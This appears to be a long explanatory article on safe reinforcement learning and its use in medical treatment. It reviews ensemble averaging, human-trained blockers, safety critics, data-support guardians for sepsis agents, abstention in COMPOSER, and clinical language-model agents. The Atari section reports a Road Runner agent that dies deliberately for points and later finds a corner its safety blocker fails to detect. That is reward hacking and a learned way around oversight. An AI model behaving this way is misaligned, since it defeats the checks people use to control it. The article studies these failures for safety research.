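Two changes reduced catastrophes without eliminating them. One was to train nine networks from different random starting points and average their estimates:

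$$\bar Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} Q_i(s,a).$$

In one published example, lava lies to the agent's left, and one of the nine networks would have gone left. If that network valued the move at +0.6 and the other eight at −0.8, the average would be −0.64, so the agent would go elsewhere.

The other change was a blocker, a classifier that learns to recognise dangerous actions. Kenton and colleagues trained it on states and actions from training, each labelled by whether a catastrophe followed. During testing, the blocker rejected any action it rated too likely to be catastrophic, and the agent tried its next-best choice. If the blocker rejected every action, the game ended. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new layouts than the plain agent, probably because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. Ending the game does little harm in a grid, but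 a hospital patient still needs some treatment even if a blocker rejects every option.

### Averaging fails in a richer game

The July 2019 version of *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* added CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin past obstacles that can kill it. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could again limit how many the agent saw in training. Averaging, which had worked in the grid, did not significantly reduce catastrophes in new CoinRun levels.

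The researchers tried the blocker only in the grid. It might well have struggled in CoinRun, because it catches only actions that cause immediate harm, and a badly timed jump can doom the agent several steps before it lands. Some medical harms are also delayed. A patient may seem to tolerate a large dose of fluid but develop swelling of the lungs hours later.

Averaging also helps only when the models make different mistakes. Nine agents trained on the same sepsis records could all overrate minimal treatment for the sickest patients, in which case their average would overrate it too.

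In CoinRun, disagreement between the models still helped to predict whether a catastrophe would occur within a few steps, so it could be used to decide when the agent should ask a human for help. A hospital could use the same signal to call a doctor, provided that it didn't do so too often. Sepsis agents could trigger too many calls, because the ones that Gottesman and colleagues trained from different random starts disagreed on most treatments.

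### A blocker trained on 120 labelled mistakes

In medicine, experts have to supply the labels that the game supplied in Kenton and colleagues' grid. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much human labour such labelling takes in three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an untrained agent play in slow motion and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe. A neural network learned to imitate these decisions and then took over the blocking.

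The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Agents with oversight learned both games without a catastrophe, whereas agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never to zero. Road Runner has more varied ways to die, and the labelled examples did not cover them all.

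The Pong blocker needed only 120 labelled catastrophes. The human time is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes required:

$$0.8\text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The middle number was small because the untrained agent constantly tried to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it tried only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

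Doctors are more like the trained agent. In the AI Clinician's records, they withheld fluid from patients with low pressure in both arteries and veins 356 times in 984,269 decisions, or about once in 2,765. A clinician reading these decisions in random order, at one minute each, would need about 5,500 hours to find 120 such errors. A computer can find them in seconds because a written rule defines them. For hazards that nobody has written down, researchers would face something closer to the slow search.

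Examples can also become scarce when an agent stays away from the places where they occur, as happened in Space Invaders. After the human blocked shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it expected no penalty, and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples there would take 70 hours, and solved the problem by starting some games in the centre or on the right.

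The Road Runner agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The blocker apparently did not detect the danger in this unusual position, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight.

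The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Hospital labels are harder to correct, but this result is a good reason to have clinicians check a sample of them.

### When a very large penalty isn't enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but had no blocker after the human left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by causing a catastrophe. It was therefore much stronger, relative to the reward, than the 30-point penalty in the AI Clinician's retraining. The agents still never fully stopped causing catastrophes.

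In Pong, the agent probably kept attempting catastrophic actions because of forgetting. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, its new experience no longer contained the mistake, and further learning gradually changed what it had learned about the zone. The probability that it would choose a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned learning off and made the agent always take its preferred action. A treatment agent that stays fixed after training should avoid this fault, but a hospital that keeps updating its agent on new patients would have to repeat the safety tests after every update.

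### How a rare danger can disappear in the average

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why rare situations may teach an agent too little. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse can score well by learning to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

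Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and score each maze from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in those mazes and nothing in the others, so

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha) \times 0 = \alpha.$$

Training never finds the perfect policy. If it accepts any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can accept this mouse. The mouse will usually fail in new mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

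The same arithmetic applies to rare patients. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes the usual treatment dangerous, and training stops once the agent is within 1% of the best possible score, the agent can mistreat all of these patients and still reach that threshold. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on what is easier for the network to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy uses a second program that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and trains the agent on those. Rare levels then appear often in training for as long as the agent fails on them. In their grid experiments, this worked better than random sampling, although agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal. The method requires a supply of rare levels and a correct reward in each. Developers of a sepsis agent could train it more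 often on the rare patients in their records, but repeating the same few cases would not add the variety that a game can provide by generating new levels.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how much harm will eventually follow an action. Unlike the blockers above, it can in principle flag a fatal jump before the agent leaves the ground. Its estimates are least reliable for situations that were rare in its training, so *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the danger of the actions the agent is currently most likely to choose. This makes the agent more cautious, but the overestimates can make so many actions look dangerous that the agent learns little about which are better.

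Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, instead concentrate the caution on actions about which the critic is uncertain, with extra weight where it predicts more harm than average. They tested the method on simulated robots. These are the average results for a vehicle that must press buttons while avoiding hazards:

| | Reward (higher is better) | Safety cost (lower is better) |
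|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 |
| Standard critic | 5.12 | 5.96 |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Bethell and colleagues' critic | 6.38 | 6.01 |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of about 40% in safety violations, but on this task that is relative to the agent with no safety critic. Agents with the two older critics had slightly fewer violations than the agent with the new one, though the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. The new critic's improvement is that the agent no longer gives up reward to become safer. Kenton and colleagues' agent did give up reward when its blocker rejected too many moves.

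Bethell and colleagues did not test their agents on hazards or tasks absent from training, so the results are not evidence of better generalisation. The method could also be risky in medicine because, where the critic's estimate of harm is very uncertain, training bases the estimate on similar cases with more certain estimates. A patient with heart failure may closely resemble patients without it on every recorded measurement, and the critic would then be trained to rate a large dose of fluid as about as safe for this patient as for the others.

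In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) address delayed danger more directly, using critics that predict whether a four-legged robot will fall within the next several steps. They combine several critics and give more weight to the pessimistic ones, which may be safer than a plain average when most of the critics are wrong. In simulation, the robots had fewer catastrophic failures, including on changed terrain. The result is encouraging for new versions of a familiar danger, since falling was also the hazard in training.

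### From game levels to patients

Training on few situations seems to have the same effect in medicine, at least in simulation. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight kinds of constrained agent to recommend insulin and meals for simulated people with diabetes. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained on one patient and tested on nine others, whose bodies responded differently to insulin.

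The aim was to keep glucose in the normal range more than 80% of the time, with a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none of the seven met either target on new patients, where their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth performed badly on both groups. Kwon and colleagues did not vary the number of training patients. Repeating the experiment with 3, 10 and 30 training patients would give a medical counterpart to the grid results.

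They also added a learned filter that predicts a patient's glucose over the next two hours and discourages doses likely to push it too high or too low. The filter uses recent readings to adjust its predictions to each new patient. In type 2 diabetes treated with an insulin pump, it raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made matters worse, because it corrected high glucose with too much insulin and then corrected the resulting low glucose with food. The learned filter could not compensate for an agent that proposed bad treatments, and its predictions could fail after an unannounced meal.

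The games also differ from a hospital in how the agent learns and what it can observe. Game agents learn by making fatal mistakes thousands of times, while a sepsis agent can learn only from the mistakes that doctors made and recorded. Game agents can also always see the lava before they step on it, but the state given to a sepsis agent may omit a patient's heart failure or wish to refuse further treatment. If it does, training on more patients would not teach the agent to recognise what is missing.

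Kenton and colleagues' results also don't cover hazards that nobody listed, because the test levels contained the same dangers as the training levels. The researchers could have tested for this by training an agent on lava alone and then adding a different deadly object to the test levels. An agent that had learned only to avoid red cells would have had no basis for avoiding the new object.

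## A sepsis agent confined to treatments its data support

An agent might avoid hazards that experts have not thought to label by staying close to what doctors have often done. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a sepsis agent this way in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. Their method learns which combinations of patient state and treatment are common in hospital records and limits how often the policy may depart from them. This restricts highly unusual doses even if nobody has written a rule against them.

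*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that agents trained on records can give a treatment a very high value simply because no record contradicts it, so they need a limit on the treatments they can choose. A common remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the estimated value of treatments missing from the records. Yan and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a series of ordinary treatments can still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly contain. For example, a moderate dose of fluid is common, but it is uncommon to give ten in a row to a patient who passes almost no urine. Their method therefore restricts patient states as well as treatments.

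### From records to policy

Training starts with a classifier, which Yan and colleagues call the guardian. It takes a state and a treatment and returns 0 if the combination is familiar and 1 if it is not. In the version used for the proofs, the familiar region is the smallest one with a polynomial boundary that contains all but a small, chosen share of the recorded combinations. Computing this region is too slow for a large dataset, so the experiments used a simpler version that scores each combination by how densely the recorded ones lie around it. The cut-off is set so that a chosen share of the records scores below it.

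The researchers then build a patient model. Given a patient's state and a treatment, it finds similar cases in the records and predicts the patient's next state from what happened next in those cases.

Finally, an algorithm called constrained policy optimisation trains the agent on simulated patients. It looks for the policy with the highest reward under two kinds of limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\hat g}^{\pi} \le \bar c_{\hat g} \quad\text{and}\quad V_{c_j}^{\pi} \le \bar c_j \;\text{ for every } j.$$

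Each $V$ is an expected total over a course of treatment in the patient model, with later steps counting for less. $V_r$ adds up the reward, $V_{\hat g}$ the unfamiliar steps, and $V_{c_j}$ the violations of written safety rule $j$. Without the limit on $V_{\hat g}$, this would be an ordinary constrained decision process.

Limiting the average number of unfamiliar steps also limits how many patients have any. If courses of treatment contain 0.05 unfamiliar steps on average (ignoring the discount), at most 5% of patients can have one or more. But those patients could all have the same uncommon disease.

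### What the guarantee covers

Yan and colleagues prove that a policy within these limits will, with high probability, keep a patient inside the data support for a set number of steps. The guarantee can fail to protect a patient if the classifier has misjudged where the data support ends, or if the patient is one of the few whom the policy takes outside it.

The proof assumes that the records are reasonably dense everywhere inside the supported region, which Yan and colleagues call a strong assumption in general. It also needs a well-tuned polynomial, a discount factor close to 1, and a patient model that closely resembles real patients. They describe their argument for extending the result from the model to real patients as heuristic. The guarantee therefore applies to simulated patients, and its extension to real ones is plausible but unproven.

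The paper also seems to understate how much data the guarantee needs. If we accept a 5% chance of a badly drawn region, and the classifier's tolerance for excluded records exceeds the theoretical one by 0.01, the published formula requires only 13 records, which is hard to believe for a region with 15 dimensions. The last line of the proof has a different expression, which gives about 15,000. The dataset is big enough for either number, but the proof assumes that records are independent, which is not true of successive records from the same patient.

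A further theorem says that the agent will also respect the written safety limits on real patients, within a margin of error. One part of this margin, for what happens after step $H$, can be compared with the largest total cost that is possible at all:

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\text{largest possible cost}} = \frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a common discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 steps, the ratio is about 82, so the theorem would put no limit on the error. A factor of 0.8 would lower the ratio to 0.06, but the first guarantee requires a factor close to 1.

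### Written limits without a guardian

The test used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour blocks. The agents chose doses of fluid and vasopressor on a continuous scale. The reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. An improvement from 2 to 1 therefore adds 0.5 to the reward, while one from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.01, so the agent earns little reward for helping the sickest patients. Two written limits required oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

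Yan and colleagues compared the full method with seven other agents. Four used CQL or a variant of it, some with a guardian and some without. The other three, like the full method, trained on the patient model, but they lacked the guardian, the written limits or both. In the table, a change score is the average change in dose from one block to the next.

| | Vasopressor change score | Fluid change score | Agreement with doctors | Estimated deaths |
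|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 48.1 | 167,000 | almost 0% | no estimate |
| Written limits only | 50.5 | 49,200 | almost 0% | no estimate |
| Guardian only | 1.24 | 985 | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| Both | 4.34 | 647 | 54.9% | 1.38% |
| Doctors | 4.34 | 648 | | 6.32% |

The agent with written limits but no guardian followed its rules, and Yan and colleagues report that it reduced the number of unsafe states compared with the doctors' care. But its vasopressor doses swung about 12 times as much as the doctors' doses. Jia and colleagues had treated sudden vasopressor changes as a hazard in their own sepsis agent, but no rule covered them here, so they were an unlabelled hazard. Training on the two written limits gave no protection against them, and the doses of the agent with neither safeguard swung by nearly the same amount.

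The limits cut the swings in fluid dose by about 70%, but the swings were still 76 times as large as the doctors'. If these scores are in millilitres, as the doctors' score of 648 suggests, the agent changed the dose by an average of 49 litres every four hours. Its good record on oxygen and urine is therefore almost meaningless, because no patient in the records can have received anything like that much, and the patient model had to predict the result from people who had received far less.

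It also makes it rather easy for the guardian to do well in the comparison. A maximum-dose filter would have blocked these prescriptions, but no agent in the comparison had only that filter. The experiment is good evidence that rules about a patient's condition aren't enough to keep treatment sensible, but weaker evidence that a hospital needs a guardian to do so.

### A guardian without written limits

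The agent with a guardian but no written limits gives more reason for optimism. It was not given the two thresholds, so low urine output was in effect an unlabelled hazard, yet it had 19.0% fewer states with too little urine than the doctors' patients. The agent with both safeguards had 19.6% fewer, so the written limits added very little.

However, the reward already favoured these improvements. The SOFA score includes the lungs and kidneys, so an agent that lowers it will tend to improve oxygen and urine output too. The reward can't fully explain the result, because the agent with neither safeguard had the same reward and had 90.7% more low-oxygen states than the doctors. The guardian probably helped by keeping the agent where the patient model was accurate enough for the reward to be useful. A hazard that the SOFA score leaves out, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, might not have improved.

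The results for the CQL agent with a guardian show why staying close to what doctors do is not enough to make an agent safe. It agreed with doctors in 90.9% of decisions, more than any other agent, and had the largest reduction in low-oxygen states, at 59.4%, but it had more low-urine states than the doctors. Yan and colleagues suggest that oxygen responds quickly to treatment, while urine output depends on delayed effects, which CQL does not model explicitly.

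### An estimated fall in deaths

The paper claims a 78% reduction in mortality, from 6.32% under the doctors to 1.38% under the full method, but both figures are predictions from the patient model. The researchers used models of this kind both to train the agent and to score it, so the score would not reveal whether the agent had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The paper is also inconsistent about whether they fitted the patient model to the training data or to the complete dataset. If they used the complete dataset, the test patients' own records helped to predict their outcomes.

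The estimate also counts only deaths within the simulated period (about three days). In Komorowski and colleagues' sepsis data, 22.5% of patients died within 90 days. If the agent prevented 4.9 deaths per 100 patients and later deaths stayed the same, mortality in such a population would fall from 22.5% to 17.6%, a relative reduction of 22%. That would still be a very large effect for better dosing of fluid and vasopressors to have, given that trials comparing restrictive with liberal fluid treatment found no difference in deaths.

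The results also do not show that the guardian itself saved lives, since adding it did not lower estimated mortality in any pair of agents. It raised the estimate from 4.86% to 5.53% for CQL and from 4.81% to 5.17% for the CQL variant. The other two agents without guardians produced simulated patients too unstable for any estimate. The lower estimates without a guardian may well be less accurate, since those agents departed further from the data.

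### Common mistakes count as familiar

A treatment is inside the data support if doctors have often done something similar, whether or not they were right. A guardian trained on the AI Clinician's records would almost certainly class leaving low blood pressure untreated as familiar, since doctors did so more than half the time.

The guardian might also discourage good treatment of rare conditions. Suppose it excludes the least familiar 5% of recorded decisions. Decision points with low arterial and venous pressure make up only 0.07% of the records, so all of them could be excluded, including the 305 at which doctors correctly gave fluid. The agent could then repeat a common mistake but not copy a rare correct decision. The guardian would also accept deliberate withdrawal of treatment from dying patients as normal practice if it is common enough in the records.

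Yan and colleagues say they added written limits partly because the records may contain unsafe treatment. The two safeguards complement each other, since the guardian covers hazards that are unusual in the records and the limits cover listed ones. Neither covers a hazard that is common in the records but missing from the list.

Leaving blood pressure out of the agent's state makes this problem worse. The state has 13 features, including age, oxygen levels and urine output. Two otherwise similar patients with mean arterial pressures of 50 and 80 therefore get the same vasopressor dose, and the guardian rates them as equally familiar. All four of the AI Clinician's dangerous scenarios depend on blood pressure, so none can be identified directly from this agent's state. The researchers could still have counted how often the agent made those four decisions, because MIMIC-III records the pressures.

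One of the study's quality measures could give a better score for a hazardous action. It is the rate at which an agent increases treatment when oxygen saturation or urine output is too low, and a high rate is considered good. But the only treatments available are fluid and vasopressors, so giving more fluid would count as appropriate even when a patient's oxygen is low because of fluid in the lungs.

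### Falling back on usual practice

An agent also needs a way to act where data are scarce. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, by Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), the agent falls back on what clinicians usually do. ECMO is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. For each group of similar patient states, the researchers counted how often clinicians had raised each of four controls, lowered it or left it unchanged. The agent may favour an option only if the group contains a minimum number of examples of it. The researchers tried minimums of 5, 10 and 15.

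Suppose clinicians faced 100 similar situations and raised the oxygen flow in 3, lowered it in 37 and left it unchanged in 60. If the agent needs at least 5 examples of an action before it can change how often that action is used, it raises the flow 3% of the time, as the clinicians did. The other 97% of the time, it either lowers the flow or leaves it unchanged, whichever has the higher estimated value.

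On data from 78 children, this agent's recommendations differed from clinicians' choices 71% less than an unconstrained agent's did, and its estimated value was higher than that of pure imitation. It always recommends a treatment, which is an advantage over an agent that stops. But where data are thin, it repeats the clinicians' mistakes about as often as they made them. It also uses a separate policy and separate counts for each control, so it could combine two familiar adjustments in a way no clinician has tried.

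### Familiar numbers, different patients

Two patients with the same recorded state may respond differently to the same dose. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a guarded agent in *MedGym*, a project that shares several researchers with the guardian study. They built a separate simulator from each patient's records, trained a CQL agent with a guardian on data from 100 simulated sepsis patients, and tested it on 10 others.

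The agent kept lactate below 4 mmol/L 89.6% of the time. Agents trained on data from each test patient's own simulator did so 99.9% of the time, though no hospital could have such data for a newly arrived patient. In a similar experiment on low blood pressure, the shared agent kept mean arterial pressure at or above 65 mmHg 65.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the patient-specific agents. The guardian evidently did not eliminate the effect of differences between the training patients and new ones, at least in simulation.

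The guardian may have reduced the time lactate spent outside the safe range. A simpler agent without it, also trained on the other patients, kept lactate in the safe range for only 78.8% of the time. But that agent also lacked CQL's conservatism, which could explain the difference. The difference could also be chance, since there were only ten patients and their results were very uneven.

Real patients from another hospital would be a harder test, partly because Yan and colleagues' guardian works only during training. If a new patient's state resembles nothing in the Boston records, the agent still recommends a dose. A hospital could run the classifier at the bedside too, but it would have to decide what to do when the classifier flags a patient as unfamiliar.

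### Declining to judge an unfamiliar patient

COMPOSER, a program that predicts sepsis, does make this check while in use. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, developed it at one hospital system and tested it at a second, with 515,720 patients in all. Every hour it compares the patient with two reference sets from the training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. For each set of $M$ examples it calculates

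$$p = \frac{\text{number of examples at least as unusual as the new patient}}{M}.$$

If 30 of 1,000 examples are at least that unusual, $p$ is 0.03. When $p$ is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER gives no risk score and labels the case "indeterminate".

In the second hospital's intensive-care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is roughly one an hour instead of six. COMPOSER also ranked patients slightly better, scoring 0.925 against 0.910 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. These improvements can't be attributed to abstaining alone, because COMPOSER also gives old measurements less weight and the ordinary network did not.

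The drawback is that many patients go without a score some of the time. COMPOSER abstained in about 20% of the hourly windows for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. The rate was lower for sepsis patients partly because the researchers chose the reference sets to avoid missing sepsis. In a typical group, 1.1% of sepsis patients had no score in any of the hours that mattered. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what staff should do differently for an indeterminate patient than for a low-risk one. They suggest separate categories, so that staff could order new laboratory tests for a patient with many missing measurements.

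Two emergency departments later began using COMPOSER. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that its use was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. The deployment was part of a programme to improve care, so other changes may have contributed, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of abstaining from that of the predictions.

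Abstaining would probably be a bigger problem for a treatment agent than for COMPOSER, because someone else must immediately choose the dose the agent didn't give. Doctors can keep looking for sepsis as usual when COMPOSER gives no score. If a treatment agent abstained in 20% of decisions, a patient with 13 decision points would have two or three such gaps, and the doctor would take over a patient whose condition partly reflects the agent's earlier doses. The agent would also tend to abstain on unusual patients, for whom the right dose is hardest to judge.

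Still, a hospital could use a rising rate of abstention as a sign that its patients or measurements no longer match the training data. Shashikumar and colleagues propose tracking the rate weekly or monthly and adjusting the model when it rises. If an agent were moved from Boston to Amsterdam, its abstention rate could show a mismatch before anyone had counted any dangerous decisions, provided that the difference appears in the agent's measurements.

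## Language-model agents whose training examples lacked a rare emergency

An agent confined to common treatments may never learn a correct treatment that doctors rarely needed. A language model that learns from worked examples has a similar problem if the examples contain few emergencies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) removed most of the emergencies from a model's examples, then tested whether it could make up for the loss by practising on simulated patients and being rewarded for good decisions. After practice, the model's average score on emergencies was higher, but it matched the best possible handling of them far less often than before.

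### Ask, then commit

The model was MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model with 4 billion parameters. Each case opens with a short description of a patient, such as an adult with acute chest pain and no test results. At every turn, the agent either asks the simulator whether one finding is present or commits to a decision, which ends the case.

There were three tasks. In medication refills, the agent decides whether to approve, change, refuse or escalate a repeat prescription. In acute diagnosis, it chooses between options such as routine evaluation, admission and emergency treatment for a patient with chest or abdominal pain. In dose adjustment, it chooses no, reduced or full treatment with an anti-clotting drug, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding.

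The reward for a case is

$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n,$$

where $\mu$ is the patient's hidden condition, $a$ the final decision, $U$ the value of that decision for that condition, and $n$ the number of questions. In acute diagnosis, emergency treatment of a real emergency is worth 0.95, so an agent that gives it after four questions scores 0.83. Admitting the same patient after one question scores 0.17. The researchers set these values by hand, and no clinical experts have validated them.

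Because they also know every probability in the simulator, they can calculate the best possible policy exactly. If $I$ is what the agent knows so far, the value of continuing optimally is

$$V(I) = \max\Big\{\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(\mu,a)\mid I],\;\; \max_q \mathbb{E}[V(I + \text{answer to } q)\mid I] - 0.03\Big\}.$$

The best policy asks another question only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking. In acute diagnosis, it asks 3.9 questions on average. Researchers who work with hospital records have no known best policy to compare against and must rely on off-policy evaluation.

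Murphy and Saenz gave each agent 12 attempts at every test case. In the results below, a case counts as solved if at least one attempt scored within 0.03 of the best policy. This measure is generous, since an agent would get only one attempt with a real patient and a lucky guess also counts. The test cases were new but came from the same simulator as the training cases, so they correspond to new patients at the same hospital rather than patients at another one.

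### Rewarding the outcome or the questions

The agents practised with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same case several times, here eight, and training compares the attempts with each other. In the standard form, which Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, set out, attempt $i$ receives the weight

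$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

With outcome-only training, everything the agent wrote in one attempt shares a single weight, so a useful question and a useless one get the same credit. Murphy and Saenz therefore tried adding a bonus for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition:

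$$R_{\text{train}} = R + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t).$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy after question $t$, a measure of uncertainty that reaches zero when the condition is known. The size of the bonus is set by $\lambda$. They also tried a version that trains questioning and deciding in separate phases. The test score never included the bonus.

These are the results for acute diagnosis. The figures for outcome-only training and the question bonus are averages of three training runs.

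| | Average reward (60 cases) | Reward in high-risk cases (2) | Moderate-risk cases solved (35) | High-risk cases solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1, 1 and 0 | 1.8 |
| Question bonus | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 1, 1 and 1 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 1 | 5.0 |

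Outcome-only training raised the average reward by 0.034, and about 0.02 of that came from asking fewer questions. The reward in high-risk cases fell by more than a third, but there were only two such cases, and the difference in how many the agents solved was due to one training run failing to solve one patient's case. The improvement from the bonus in moderate-risk cases is better supported, because the difference was large and there were 35 patients.

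None of these agents handled emergencies well. The best policy scores 0.83 in both high-risk cases, while the trained agents in the table averaged about what they would have scored by admitting the patient. The bonus kept the agent's poor performance in emergencies from getting worse.

The way the bonus measures uncertainty may explain why it helped mainly in moderate-risk cases. The test set had 23 low-risk, 35 moderate-risk and 2 high-risk patients. With those proportions, learning whether a patient is at low or moderate risk removes, on average, over four times as much uncertainty as learning whether the patient is an emergency. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that the bonus rewards certainty even when the added certainty doesn't change the decision, and suggest rewarding questions for their effect on the decision instead.

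Training in separate phases looked better after 40 of the 60 training steps, when the agent solved both high-risk cases and scored 0.248 on them. However, the researchers chose that step using the test cases, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The agent also asked so many questions that the share of low-risk cases it solved fell from 48% to 4%. Two unnecessary questions are enough to fail a case, so the drop is more a sign of wasted time than of danger.

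The right size of bonus differs between tasks. In dose adjustment, a useful question removes about 0.33 units of entropy, so the bonus, $\lambda \times 0.33$, offsets the 0.03 penalty for asking when $\lambda$ is about 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent asked 2.7 questions, close to the best policy's 2.8. With $\lambda = 0.03$ it asked 1.2, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ it asked 4.1, because the bonus for a typical question was then more than twice the penalty.

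Other studies support rewarding the process. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to judge whether published evidence links a gene to a disease. With outcome rewards alone, it reached 73% accuracy, but its evidence-gathering matched the experts' poorly, at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a reward for making the right checks raised the match to 0.52 and accuracy to 75%. In *MedDDC-Eval*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients. When they removed the reward for correct diagnoses, the agent found its information faster but supported fewer correct diagnoses. Both results suggest that the findings about questioning are not limited to one small model, though neither concerns dangerous treatment.

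### A higher average and worse high-risk care

The refill task shows most clearly how an average can hide a loss. For this task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the agent on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then let it practise.

| | Average reward (60 cases) | Reward in high-risk cases (7) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
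| Then outcome-only practice | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then practice with question bonus | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The examples made the agent more careful, which helped high-risk patients but made it waste questions on the others. Practice then made the agent less careful, and both practised agents did worse with high-risk patients than the original model, although they had the highest average rewards in the table.

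Outcome-only practice lowered each high-risk patient's score by 0.163 points, or 1.14 points for all seven. Asking each of the other 53 patients one fewer question adds 1.59 points in total, so the average can rise even if nobody gets a better decision. The saved questions explain only 0.045 of the 0.113 rise, so some of the other patients must have got better decisions too. High-risk patients' scores also fell with the bonus, even though it directly rewarded careful questioning.

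Counting solved cases would not have shown this at all, because both practised agents still solved every high-risk case at least once in 12 attempts, even though their usual attempt had become much worse.

The results for dose adjustment were different. Outcome-only practice raised the reward for patients at high risk of a clot from 0.396 to 0.627. But the agent asked only one question in 91% of cases and leaned towards aggressive treatment, which suits patients likely to have a clot but endangers those likely to bleed. A cruder policy can therefore also raise the score in one high-risk group.

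### Removing the emergencies

For the coverage-gap experiment, Murphy and Saenz returned to acute diagnosis and changed the training examples. Supervised fine-tuning used 800 conversations in the style of the other tasks, many of them showing what the best policy would do. In one version they removed all the high-risk conversations, and in another they kept 30% of them. If 7% of the 800 were high-risk, as in the test set, the second version kept about 17 of 56.

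The agent trained without high-risk examples never chose emergency treatment in the sampled conversations, so practice would have had no correct attempt to reinforce. The researchers continued only with the milder version, in which the agent chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled conversations.

The agent was tested on 200 new cases, 14 of them high-risk, and 14 high-risk cases give much firmer results than two. Its average reward was 0.337 overall but −0.285 in the high-risk cases. Admitting all 14 patients after three questions would have scored 0.11, so the agent must often have chosen something much worse than admission.

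It still solved all 14 cases at least once. If an agent succeeds in 21% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 12 is

$$1 - 0.79^{12} \approx 94\%,$$

so a perfect record on this measure is compatible with failing most patients.

The agent then practised in one of two ways, with the question bonus or with separate phases.

| | Average reward (200 cases) | Reward in high-risk cases | High-risk cases solved | Low-risk cases solved | Questions |
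|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the biased examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 92% | 3.0 |
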